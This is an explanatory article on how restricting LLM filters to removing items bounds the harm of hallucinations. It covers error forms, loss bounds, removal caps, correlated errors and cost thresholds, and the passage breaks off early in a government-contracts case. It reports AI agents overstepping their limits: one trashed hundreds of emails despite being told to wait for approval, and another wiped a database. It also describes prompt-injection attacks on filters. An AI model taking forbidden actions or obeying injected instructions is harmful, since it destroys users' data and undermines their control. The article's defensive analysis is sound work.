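# Hallucination in LLM filters: how limiting a model to removing items bounds the damage of its errors

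## What an LLM filter does and what hallucination means in it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read an item of text and return a verdict on it. Companies and researchers use this to thin out queues that are too long for people to read, such as security alerts, search results for medical reviews, and warnings about program code. LLMs also produce made-up information, a failure known as hallucination. How much harm this does depends largely on what the model is allowed to do to the queue. A model that can only remove items can do damage in fewer ways than one that can also write new ones.

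A static analyser reads source code without running it and warns of possible bugs. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs its own analyser on every code change. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 of these warnings from Tencent's advertising software, all of which human reviewers had already judged. Only 105 pointed to bugs. The other 328, or 76%, were false alarms, and the share rises above 90% if one includes the records that the researchers discarded because the surrounding code was missing. A reviewer spends about 10 minutes on a warning, and a second reviewer checks any warning that the first calls false, so the 328 false alarms took roughly 110 hours to review.

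Analysers over-warn by design, since their makers prefer false alarms to missed bugs. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a typical case, in which the analyser CodeQL warns of a possible SQL injection (untrusted text that ends up inside a database command) after tracing a path from the user's input to the database query. The path is spurious, but recognising that requires working out what the program does to a list along the way, which CodeQL does not do.

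The LLM runs after the analyser. In one of the set-ups Du and colleagues tested, the model receives the warning and the code around the reported line, including the functions that call it and the functions it calls. This code can run to hundreds of lines. The model returns a verdict, bug or false alarm, with an explanation. Across all their LLM methods, a verdict took between 2 and 110 seconds on average and cost at most 12 cents.

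Some filters let the model decline to decide, as well as remove or keep an item. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex 200 warnings about Android device drivers. Codex received each warning's reported location and the chain of function calls leading to it, and could read the whole kernel source. If it declined to decide on a warning, the warning stayed in the queue.

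### Terms

A *filter* is a system that decides whether each item in a queue stays or goes. A *remove-only filter* may take items out but may not add or edit any. A *real item* is one that should stay, such as a true bug or a study that belongs in a medical review, and a *worthless item* is one that should go. A *wrong removal* takes out a real item, and a *wrong keep* leaves a worthless one in. A filter *abstains* when it returns no decision on an item, and a remove-only filter then leaves that item in. The *removed pile* is everything the filter has taken out. The *reference standard* is the judgement, usually human, that researchers score the filter's decisions against.

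Three rates describe most of what a filter does:

- *Base rate*: the share of real items in the queue before filtering. In the Tencent set it is 105 out of 433, or 24%.
- *Recall*: the share of real items that the filter keeps. The method LLM4PFA, which has the model check whether the program can ever reach the reported error, kept 88% of the Tencent bugs when it ran on Claude Opus 4.
- *Workload saved*: the share of the queue that nobody has to read because the filter removed it. The same method removed 94% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 12% of the bugs, which together come to about 74% of the whole queue.

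Papers use different names for a filter's errors. Most count the real item as the "positive", so a wrong removal is a false negative and a wrong keep is a false positive. Some count the false alarm as the positive instead, and "recall" then means the share of false alarms caught. Du and colleagues report both figures side by side, so a careless reader could mistake the 94% for the 88%.

### Hallucination in a classifier

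*LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making LLM applications accountable, defines a hallucination as fluent, well-formed output that has no support in the model's input, any documents retrieved for it, or the world. The definition does not depend on how confident the output sounds, since a model may hedge on a well-supported claim and assert an unsupported one. *HalluLens* (2025), a test suite, distinguishes extrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the training data, from intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the input. Intrinsic hallucination matters more in a filter because most of the evidence is in the item being filtered.

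These definitions were developed for models that write prose. A filter is a classifier, which picks a label from a short list. Hallucination in a filter can take four forms: an answer outside the allowed labels, an item number that does not exist, a valid label based on invented evidence, and a confident label where none fits.

A model can give an answer outside the allowed labels, such as "probably-harmless" when the only options are "remove" and "keep". Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, measured how often this happens with three small models that eBay trained to sort customer messages into 112 topics. Between 0.11% and 0.26% of 39,172 test messages got a topic that was not on the list. The invented topics were plausible, such as "shipping-issue", and the largest model produced the most. Models without such training can do much worse. *Can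 LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes models that were asked which of two sentences contained a hallucination and answered "both" or "neither", or started translating. *CEI* (2026), a test of how models read implied meaning, notes that off-list emotion labels are frequent even under explicit instructions. But *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) reports no such label in any of its experiments. The rate depends on the model and the task, and it is not safe to assume it is zero.

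A model can invent item numbers when it handles a batch and has to say which items it means. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three models on ranking genes from a supplied table. ChatGPT and Gemini returned only genes from the table, while Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that were not in it. These looked like proper gene names and recurred run after run, so repeating the question would not have exposed them. Rates are higher when a model has to produce codes from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that 18% to 54% of the clinical codes that LLMs produced without a lookup tool were invalid. In most settings, over 99% of the invalid codes had a wrong check digit, which simple arithmetic can catch. A filter is normally given the item numbers, so the gene test is the closer comparison.

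A valid label resting on invented evidence is harder to spot. Li and colleagues describe a bug in an Android audio driver that copies numbers into an array with 16 slots. A check just before the copying loop rejects any count above 16, so someone who reads only those lines will conclude that the array cannot overflow. But the user controls the count, a 64-bit number that can be negative. A negative count passes the check, and the program then truncates it to 32 bits, which turns −(2³² − 17) into 17, so the loop runs past the end of the array. The no-bug verdict depends on a lower limit of zero that the program never enforces. An earlier LLM-based filter and a human review both missed this bug.

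That is hallucination by the *LAAF* definition, since it is a fluent claim that the input does not support, though one could instead call it bad reasoning. It is common enough to matter. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a small test program around each warning, then checked the program with a conventional analyser. When the model was free to choose the input values, the set-up removed nine of the 40 confirmed bugs, eight of them because the model had assumed too narrow a range of inputs.

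The remaining kind of hallucination is a confident label on an item that no label fits. Researchers usually test for it by deleting the right answer from a multiple-choice question. An early study, *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), asked models to match bank customers' queries to one of 77 intents. When the right intent was removed and "none-of-them" was added, GPT-4 chose "none-of-them" 1.83% of the time. Some of the remaining intents may have been close to correct, which would make the wrong answers a little more reasonable. On simple reading questions, GPT-4 scored 80%, compared with 96% for people.

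Newer models do better, but unevenly. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) told models to abstain if no option was valid and announced a penalty for wrong picks. On mathematics questions whose correct option had been removed, the models still chose a wrong option 9.9% to 52.2% of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Ignorance explains only part of this, because GPT-5 still picked a wrong option in 10.2% of cases on questions it had answered correctly every time when the correct option was present. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, but stating explicitly that there might be no valid option helped a good deal more.

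Medical questions gave worse results. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* that five models answered 53% to 82% of the questions that had no correct option. A safety-oriented prompt lowered the average only from about 70% to 48%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the range across eleven models was 12% to 97.5%.

Exam questions with a part missing are artificial, and a warning is always either a bug or not, but the tendency to answer when the material does not settle the question carries over to filters. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) shows a version of this tendency in ordinary classification, where models sorted reports of attacks by type. On the leftover category "Unknown", LLMs that had not been trained on labelled examples scored between 0.03 and 0.09 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both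 missed and mistaken labels. Models trained on such examples scored 0.61 to 0.65. The Codex test is closer to the filters discussed here. Codex could abstain on any of the 200 warnings, but Li and colleagues recorded one abstention, and Codex removed 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs. When also told to put avoiding missed bugs first, it abstained four times and removed 11.

Two of these forms, invented labels and invented item numbers, have no effect if the software accepts only permitted labels and item numbers that occur in the queue. Some classifiers need no such check because they derive the label from a probability and cannot produce any other word. The check does not catch two related errors. A model can return a number that belongs to a different item in the queue. It can also leave items out of its answer, as *Likert or Not* (2025) observed when LLMs ranked batches of documents. If the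 filter's answer is a list of items to keep, any item the model leaves out is removed.

Invented evidence and forced choices still occur when a model can only remove items, but they are harder to see. Because the model outputs a single permitted word, the reader doesn't see the made-up input range or the unfounded confidence, only a wrong decision that removes a real bug or leaves a false alarm in the queue. The restriction keeps anything the model makes up from reaching the reader as a new item. However, hallucination now looks like any other mistake, so it has to be measured by counting mistakes.

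### A queue of 1,000 items

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 items, 50 of them real. A remove-only filter takes out 760 of the 950 worthless items and, by mistake, 2 of the 50 real ones.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left in the queue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real items | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Worthless items | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 762 | 238 |

The base rate is 5%. Recall is 48 out of 50, or 96%, and the workload saved is 762 out of 1,000, or about 76%. There are 2 wrong removals and 190 wrong keeps. Of the 238 items left, 48 are real, so the real share rises from 5% to about 20%. A reader now goes through about five items for each real one, instead of 20.

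The same sum works for any queue. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the share of worthless items that the filter removes:

real share after filtering = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

With *b* = 0.05, *r* = 0.96 and *s* = 0.80, the share of the filtered queue that is real is 0.048 / 0.238, or about 0.20. At the Tencent base rate of 24%, the same *r* and *s* would give a share of about 0.60. This share therefore means little without the base rate.

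Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the number people usually ask for, and here it is close to useless. This filter makes 48 + 760 = 808 correct decisions, so its accuracy is 80.8%. Compare it with two policies that need no model at all:

| Policy | Accuracy | Recall | Workload saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The filter above | 80.8% | 96% | 76.2% |
| Remove everything | 95% | 0% | 100% |
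| Keep everything | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Removing everything scores 14 points higher on accuracy but loses every real item. Accuracy gives each item the same weight, so when 95% of the queue is worthless, 95% of the score depends on worthless items. The filter could lose all 48 real items it now keeps and still have the same accuracy if it removed 48 more worthless ones. Whether that would be acceptable depends on how much harm each error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

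This also happens with real systems. One that Du and colleagues ran on the Tencent warnings was LineVul, an older and smaller language model trained to spot vulnerable code. It classified every warning as a false alarm, which gave it an accuracy of 0.76 and a recall of zero. With prompting alone, none of the four LLMs they tested got above 0.72 accuracy in any of four prompt styles, so LineVul would rank above all of them by accuracy. Claude Opus 4 with a plain prompt had an accuracy of just 0.40, but it kept 83% of the bugs and removed 26% of the false alarms, which is at least some use to a reviewer.

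The results were closer on the 200 Android warnings, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, an LLM filter called BugLens reached 76.5% accuracy and removed 14 of the bugs. The system that Li and colleagues built, which leaves the final decision to a conventional analyser, reached 71.0% and removed none of the bugs. Deleting every warning would have scored 80%, because only 40 of the 200 were confirmed bugs.

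## Choosing what the model may do to the queue

The damage a hallucination can do depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do to the queue. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software makers, uses the term "excessive agency" for the mistake of letting a model do too much. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises withholding every function the task does not need, whether the concern is hallucination or an attack. A program that summarises someone's email, for example, has to read messages but should not be able to send or delete them. Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications and, according to SC Media, ranks third in the new edition that OWASP (2026) published in August.

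### Six permissions

The table sets out six permissions that a designer can grant, with the worst that a hallucination can do under each.

| Permission | What the model does | Worst result of a hallucination | Can invented content reach the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Marks items, which all stay in place | The reader skips a real item that the model marked as worthless | Not if the marks come from a fixed list |
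| Reorder | Changes the order of the items | A real item sinks below the point where the reader stops | No |
| Hide | Moves items to a removed pile | Nobody sees a real item unless someone checks the pile | No |
| Delete | Destroys items | A real item is gone for good | No |
| Edit | Rewrites items | A real item now describes something false or harmless | Yes, inside a genuine item |
| Add | Writes new items | The reader acts on something that does not exist | Yes, in any number |

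A remove-only filter can hide or delete.

Flagging can cause readers to miss real items even though it leaves every item in place. It saves work only once readers start skipping the items marked as worthless, and a real item that everyone skips is missed just as if it had been hidden. Flags may also come with an explanation, and if the model writes it freely, readers see whatever it invents. In the Android audio driver case, they would see a made-up lower limit of zero, given as a reason to ignore a real bug.

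Reordering has a similar problem. If a reader has time for only 238 of 1,000 items, moving an item to place 239 removes it in practice, though a reader with more time can still reach it.

Whether a model deletes items or hides them matters only when something goes wrong, but then it can matter a lot. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It trashed and archived hundreds of them. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, as she recounts in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Agents can also work faster than anyone can react. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's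 database in nine seconds.

Yue meant to let the agent flag emails, but the software also let it delete them, and only a sentence in its instructions was meant to prevent that. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that her real inbox was too big for the agent's working memory, so the agent compressed the conversation and lost her instruction. Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, but the rule is still only an instruction there and could fail again.

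Editing can put invented content inside a genuine item. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how well 19 LLMs preserve documents that they edit. They had each model make a change and then reverse it, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again, and compared the result with the original. After 20 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing in the document marked them. Python code was the only one of 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content. Giving four of the models tools for handling files and running code made their results slightly worse.

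A filter that rewords each warning once is closer to the first two steps of this test, after which the same three models had lost 3% to 6%. Rewording a warning is easier than reorganising a ledger, so such a filter may lose less. But a reader who sees only the reworded warning can't tell whether it still points to the right line of code.

A model that can add items to the queue can invent as many as fit in its output, so adding is the most important permission for a remove-only filter to exclude.

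### The bound

Suppose the model returns the numbers of the items to remove, and the software copies all the others from the original queue. The output is then a subset of the input, whatever the model returns, so no invented item can reach the reader.

Software has to do the copying, because a model told to select text may write its own instead. An LLM tested in *LaMSUM* (2024) could explain what it means to summarise by picking out existing sentences, but when asked to do this with 50 sentences, it wrote a summary in its own words.

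Now compare the filter with having no filter at all. A wrong keep adds no harm, since the reader would have had to read that item anyway. The only new harm comes from real items that the filter removes. Give each real item a value, meaning the cost of losing it, and give worthless items a value of zero. The total loss is the sum of the values of the removed items. If the software allows at most *m* removals, and the most valuable item in the queue is worth *V*, the sum has at most *m* terms and none of them is larger than *V*:

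total loss ≤ *m* × *V*

This argument does not depend on the model being accurate. It holds even if the model hallucinates, if it returns random numbers, or if an attacker controls it completely.

The limit *m* × *V* can be very loose when one item is worth more than the rest together. In the example queue of 1,000 warnings with 50 real bugs, suppose that missing one particular bug costs $100,000 and missing any of the others costs $1,000. With at most 10 removals, *m* × *V* is $1 million, yet missing all 50 bugs would cost only $149,000. Adding up the 10 most valuable items gives a better limit of $109,000. If the software also blocks the removal of the $100,000 item, the limit falls to $10,000. The designer can therefore greatly reduce the limit by exempting the most valuable items, provided they can be recognised without relying on the model. For instance, the software could exempt all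 warnings about the code that handles payments.

The worst case is usually far from what happens on an ordinary day. The expected loss is

expected loss = *n* × *b* × *w* × *c*

where *b* is the base rate, *w* is the wrong-removal rate (the share of real items that the filter removes, or 1 minus recall) and *c* is the average cost of a wrong removal. In the example queue, *w* is 4%, so the filter is expected to lose 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 real items, at a cost of 2*c*.

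Setting *c* to the average value of a real item is correct only if the filter is no more likely to remove valuable items than less valuable ones. The average here is $2,980, which gives an expected loss of $5,960. Suppose the filter still removes two bugs on average but has a 50% chance of removing the $100,000 one. The expected loss is then $50,000 for that bug plus $1,500 for the others, nearly nine times the $5,960 estimate at the same recall. This could easily happen in practice, because a filter is more likely to remove a bug that is hard to recognise, like the one in the audio driver, and such a bug may also stay in a product for a long time.

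Errors in a model that writes its own findings have no such link to the queue. If the queue contains no real items, *b* is zero and a remove-only filter can't lose anything, but a model that writes findings can invent a bug even when the queue is empty. A designer could limit the number of findings, but that wouldn't limit their content. The harm from an invented finding depends on what the reader does about it, and a team might spend a week rewriting code that was fine. A remove-only filter can lose at most what was already in the queue, and the designer can estimate that loss before choosing a model.

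A remove-only filter can't find a bug that the analyser missed or correct a misleading warning. Anyone who needs either has to let the model do more than remove items, or run a second system and send its output to readers separately.

### Removal caps

A removal cap is a limit on how many items the filter may take out, and it sets *m* in the bound. In the example queue, a cap has the following effect if every removal happens to hit a real item:

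| Removals allowed | Most real items lost | Lowest possible recall | Most workload saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 (no cap) | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 762 | 50 | 0% | 76.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 5% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.5% |

The cap guarantees some recall only if it is smaller than the number of real items, and a cap that small saves almost no work. The trade-off is a little better, though still poor, where real items are common. Of the 433 Tencent warnings, 105 pointed to bugs, so a cap of 50 would guarantee a recall of at least 52% and save at most 11.5% of the workload. A filter that saves most of the work can have high recall only if the model is good at telling real items from worthless ones, and a cap does not make the model better at this.

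Caps are more useful against a sudden breakdown. OWASP recommends limiting how many actions a system can take in a given period. These limits slow the damage and give people more time to notice it, though they do not prevent it. If OpenClaw had been able to move only 20 emails an hour, Yue would have lost at most 20 while she was running to her computer.

A cap can also serve as an alarm. If a filter normally removes about 760 items out of 1,000, the designer might set the cap at 800. If the model then marks 950 for removal, the software should leave every item in the queue. Carrying out only the first 800 removals would also stay within the cap, but it could still lose all 50 real items.

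### Filters in series

Designers sometimes run several filters in sequence, with each filter reading only what the previous one kept. A real item has to pass all of them, so if their errors are independent, the recalls multiply. Three filters with a recall of 95% each keep 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the real items and lose about one in seven.

The filters' errors may not be independent. The chain keeps 95% of real items if all three filters would remove the same 5%, and 85% if each would remove a different 5%, so the 86% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

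Another option is to remove an item only if all three filters reject it. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming each filter alone keeps 95% of the real items and removes 80% of the worthless ones.

| Arrangement | Recall if errors are independent | Possible range | Worthless items removed if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One filter | 95% | – | 80% | – |
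| In series: any filter can remove | 86% | 85–95% | 99% | 80–100% |
| All three must agree to remove | 99.99% | 95–100% | 51% | 40–80% |

Requiring all three filters to agree before removing an item gives 99.99% recall only if their errors are independent. If they all fail on the same items, using three is no safer than using one.

LLMs seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The vote may have fallen short partly because weaker models outvoted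 better ones.

The 87% does not carry over directly to filters, because with only two labels, any two models that are both wrong about an item give the same answer. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) defines correlation this way for panels of LLM judges, and shows mathematically that while errors remain positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence more judges can add. Anyone who combines filters should therefore test the whole combination on one set of labelled items. Recall calculated by assuming independent errors could be too low for a chain and too high for a system that requires agreement to remove an item.

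### Items written by an attacker

The bound also covers deliberate attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a line in a résumé telling the model to rate this candidate best. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build LLM systems that limit what such instructions can achieve.

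One of these is the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password or payment settings. The model matches the customer's request to one of these actions, and ordinary software carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim that this makes an agent immune to prompt injections. For an assistant that manages files, they call the immunity trivial, because the model never looks at the files. They also acknowledge that developers have to write every command in advance, which gives up most of an LLM's ability to handle vague searches. A chatbot limited to requests like those on a list will also turn away reasonable ones that nobody thought of.

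A remove-only filter also has a fixed list of actions, but it isn't immune, because it has to read items that an attacker may have written. The *map-reduce* pattern from the same paper is a closer match. A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. If the task is to find invoices, an attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice but can't use it to change how the system treats any other file.

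A model that reads the whole queue in one call can follow an instruction in one item when it judges another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a résumé that tells the model to ignore all candidates who worked for a certain company. If each résumé gets its own call, an applicant can still boost their own ranking but cannot use instructions to discredit other applicants.

With one call per item, a malicious item can at most cause a wrong decision about itself. In some queues that is all the attacker wants. For example, someone who has broken into a network would like the alert about the break-in to disappear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list hiding or deleting information among the aims of an attacker who targets an email assistant. They also propose a general rule that untrusted text must never be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Removing a true security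 alert is surely such an action, so an LLM filter that removes alerts based on text an attacker can influence breaks the rule, even if it can choose from only a few labels.

### How readers interpret the items that are left

The bound covers only the items the filter removes, but readers may also take a short or empty queue as proof that nothing is wrong.

Suppose a weekly queue has an even chance of containing one real item and otherwise contains none. A reader checks everything the filter left and finds nothing real. If the filter's recall is 96%, there is a 4% chance that it removed a real item (0.02 / 0.52). If its recall is 65%, which is what BugLens achieved on the Android warnings, the chance is 26%. A team that releases software because the reader found nothing should include the loss from a mistaken release in the value of each item, or the bound will be too low.

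A selection of genuine items can also mislead. The best evidence comes from extractive summaries, which contain only whole or partial sentences copied from a source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had 16 systems summarise 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The systems predate today's LLMs, and one took the first three sentences of each article. Four annotators looked for misleading passages in the 1,600 summaries, with two checking each summary.

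At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, and they leave behind thousands of pounds of rubbish, which an Indian army team was planning to clean up. One summary left out the sentence about rubbish, so the words "That's why" made the climbers' failure seem to be the reason for the clean-up. Another summary joined two fragments so that 200 climbers seemed to have died while clearing up rubbish, when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

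| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---:|
| A word such as "he" or "that" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connecting word such as "but" lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in some other way, for example through biased selection | 4.9% |
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Two passages seem connected when they are not | 1.1% |

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies of summaries that models wrote in their own words, also based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. One found that the source did not support about 30% of the summaries, and the other judged about 42% unfaithful. That 30% is not comparable to the 30.3%, because only two of the problems in the table, wrong referents and false connections, make a summary claim something that its source does not support. Together they affect at most 5% of the extractive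 summaries. The studies used different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that copying prevents most unsupported claims, though summaries can still mislead the reader in other ways.

Most of the problems arose because sentences in an article depend on one another. Warnings and search results depend on one another less, so a filter that removes whole items should cause fewer of these problems. Biased selection is still a danger. For example, if a medical review covers ten trials of a drug, five of which found a benefit, and a filter removes four of the other five, the reader sees five successes and one failure. The reader will probably reach the wrong conclusion, even though all six trials are genuine.

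This example also breaks an assumption behind the bound. Adding up values only works if the harm from losing one item does not depend on which others are missing. Losing one of the five unfavourable trials might do little harm, but losing four could reverse the result of the review. The loss is still limited because the filter can only remove so many items, but it may exceed *m* × *V*. The designer would have to work out how much harm the worst possible set of *m* removals would do.

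More recent systems that can only copy text have a similar weakness. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied word for word, and calls the result "hallucination-free". In a small test of 100 pairs of a question and a retrieved passage, the LLMs that selected the text found between 41% and 73% of the relevant words, depending on the model and the prompt. More than half of the words they selected were irrelevant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that answers questions about medicines with passages from the official leaflet. All the text it shows is real, but a user could manipulate it into leaving out the warnings about who should not take the drug.

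Sometimes the reader of a filtered queue is another model. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly without help and added a statement that was true but did not apply to the question. The models switched to a prepared wrong answer 29% of the time on average. One weak model raised that average, and the other five ranged from 16% to 26%. When the added statement was relevant but false, the average was 75%. These results support keeping invented text away from a later model, but they also show that true text can mislead it.

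Omissions are hard to detect automatically. Zhang and colleagues tried five existing measures of summary quality on their 1,600 summaries, and the best had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human judgements. A measure they designed for the purpose reached 0.54. The problem persists with LLMs, as all the models that summarised books for *FABLES* (2024) left out key information. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. A check for omissions therefore has to use the source. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for summaries of hospital records by picking out the most important sentences in the record and showing a reviewer those that the summary does not cover.

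Omissions are easier to trace in a remove-only filter than in a summary, provided the filter hides items instead of deleting them. A summary mixes and rewrites its sources, so finding what is missing takes a model or a careful reader. With a filter, software can compare the input with the output and list every missing item, though someone still has to judge which of those items were real.

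## Weighing a wrong removal against a wrong keep

A filter that removes more items saves more reading time but also loses more items worth keeping. Its designer has to decide how sure the model must be that an item is worthless before the software removes it. The answer depends on how much harm a wrong removal does compared with a wrong keep.

### The decision rule

Let *C_r* be the cost of a wrong removal, *C_k* the cost of a wrong keep, and *p* the probability that a given item is worthless. If the filter removes the item, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it was real, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_r*. If the filter keeps it, the expected cost is *p* × *C_k*. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C_r* is less than *p* × *C_k*, which rearranges to

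*p* > *C_r* / (*C_r* + *C_k*)

If a wrong removal is 100 times as bad as a wrong keep, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. A ratio of 10 gives 91%, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 99.9%. Only the ratio matters, so the designer can measure the harm in money, hours or any other unit that applies to both errors.

At Tencent, a wrong keep takes up about 20 minutes of reviewers' time. Suppose a bug that slips through takes two working days (960 minutes) more to deal with than one caught in review. The threshold is then 960/980, or 98%. Review time is easy to measure, but the extra time for a missed bug is mostly guesswork. If it were four days, the threshold would be 99%, which would halve the risk that the filter may take with each item.

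The relative harm of a wrong removal and a wrong keep also determines whether a filter is worth having. The filter makes 2 wrong removals and 190 wrong keeps in the example queue of 1,000 items, 50 of which are real. The table compares the total harm from these errors with that of the two policies that need no model, counting each wrong keep as 1.

| Cost of a wrong removal | The filter | Keep everything | Remove everything |
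|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 192 | 950 | 50 |
| 10 | 210 | 950 | 500 |
| 100 | 390 | 950 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,190 | 950 | 50,000 |

The filter is the best of the three options when a wrong removal is between about 4 and 380 times as bad as a wrong keep. Accuracy weights both errors equally, as in the top row, which is why removing everything had the highest accuracy. Above 380, reading the whole queue is better than using this filter.

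The rule applies to each item separately, so passing it on average is not enough. At a ratio of 100, this filter passes easily on average, since 760 of its 762 removals, or 99.7%, were correct. But suppose the model was almost certain about 700 of the removals and less sure about the other 62, and both real items were among the 62. Only 97% of those 62 were worthless, so the filter should have kept them all. That would have added 60 wrong keeps but avoided two wrong removals, which are as bad as 200 wrong keeps.

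### What the rule assumes

Above all, the rule depends on the model's probabilities being right. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 items a 99.5% chance of being worthless, and a wrong removal is 100 times as bad as a wrong keep. If the 99.5% is right, removing all the items loses 5 real ones, which is as bad as 500 wrong keeps, and avoids 995 wrong keeps. If only 95% of the items are worthless, removing them all loses 50 real ones, which is as bad as 5,000 wrong keeps, and avoids 950. The rule leads to removal in both cases because it uses the model's figure.

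There is little reason to accept such figures without checking them. Codex almost never declined to decide on the Android warnings, yet it removed nearly half of the confirmed bugs. A designer should therefore choose the threshold by testing the filter on labelled items.

The rule also assumes that the designer knows how much losing each item would cost. If reading a warning costs $20, the threshold is 98% for a bug that would cost $1,000 and 99.98% for one that would cost $100,000. If the software can recognise warnings about the more expensive bugs, it should apply the higher threshold to them.

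Finally, the harm from an error must not depend on what happens to the other items. This condition fails when several missing trials together overturn the result of a medical review. It also fails when the reader runs out of time, because each worthless item then takes the place of one the reader could have read.

### Comparing with no filter

A filter that loses 2 of 50 real items is worse than no filter only if somebody would otherwise read the whole queue.

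Suppose the reader has time for 200 of the 1,000 items, and the queue is in no useful order. Without a filter, about 5% of those 200 are real, so the reader finds about 10. The filter leaves 238 items, 48 of them real, so the reader finds about 40 by reading 200 of them. The reader misses about 40 real items without the filter and about 10 with it, including the two it removed. Without the filter, each of those two had only a one in five chance of being read.

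| Items the reader has time for | Real items found without the filter | Real items found with it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 500 | 25 | 48 |
| 960 | 48 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 48 |

The filter's recall is 96%, so it helps any reader who would get through less than 96% of the queue. In other queues, too, a filter helps readers who would get through a smaller share of the queue than the filter's recall, provided they have time to finish what it leaves.

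The gain is smaller if the queue is already in a useful order. Suppose the analyser sorts its warnings by severity, which puts 45 of the 50 real ones among the first 200. The reader then finds 45 without an LLM, and the filter, which keeps 48, could add at most three. A fair comparison is between the filter and what people would otherwise do, such as run a keyword search or hire another reader with the money spent on the LLM.

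Some queues have no backlog. Contracts and grants normally run their course unless someone ends them, so without a filter they would all stay. Every wrong removal that takes effect is therefore a loss caused by adding the filter.

### When removal is the injury

With code warnings, the team that saves reading time is usually also the team that suffers when the filter removes a warning about a real bug. When each item is somebody's grant, job application or benefit claim, a wrong removal harms that person instead. The filter still can't invent a grant, but this doesn't help the people whose grants it wrongly removes. The designer may also set *C_r* too low, because someone else is harmed by the error.

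#### Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals, has about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned the software engineer Sahil Lavingia to review them. He had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version of an LLM script for the review on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it marked, and interviewed him.

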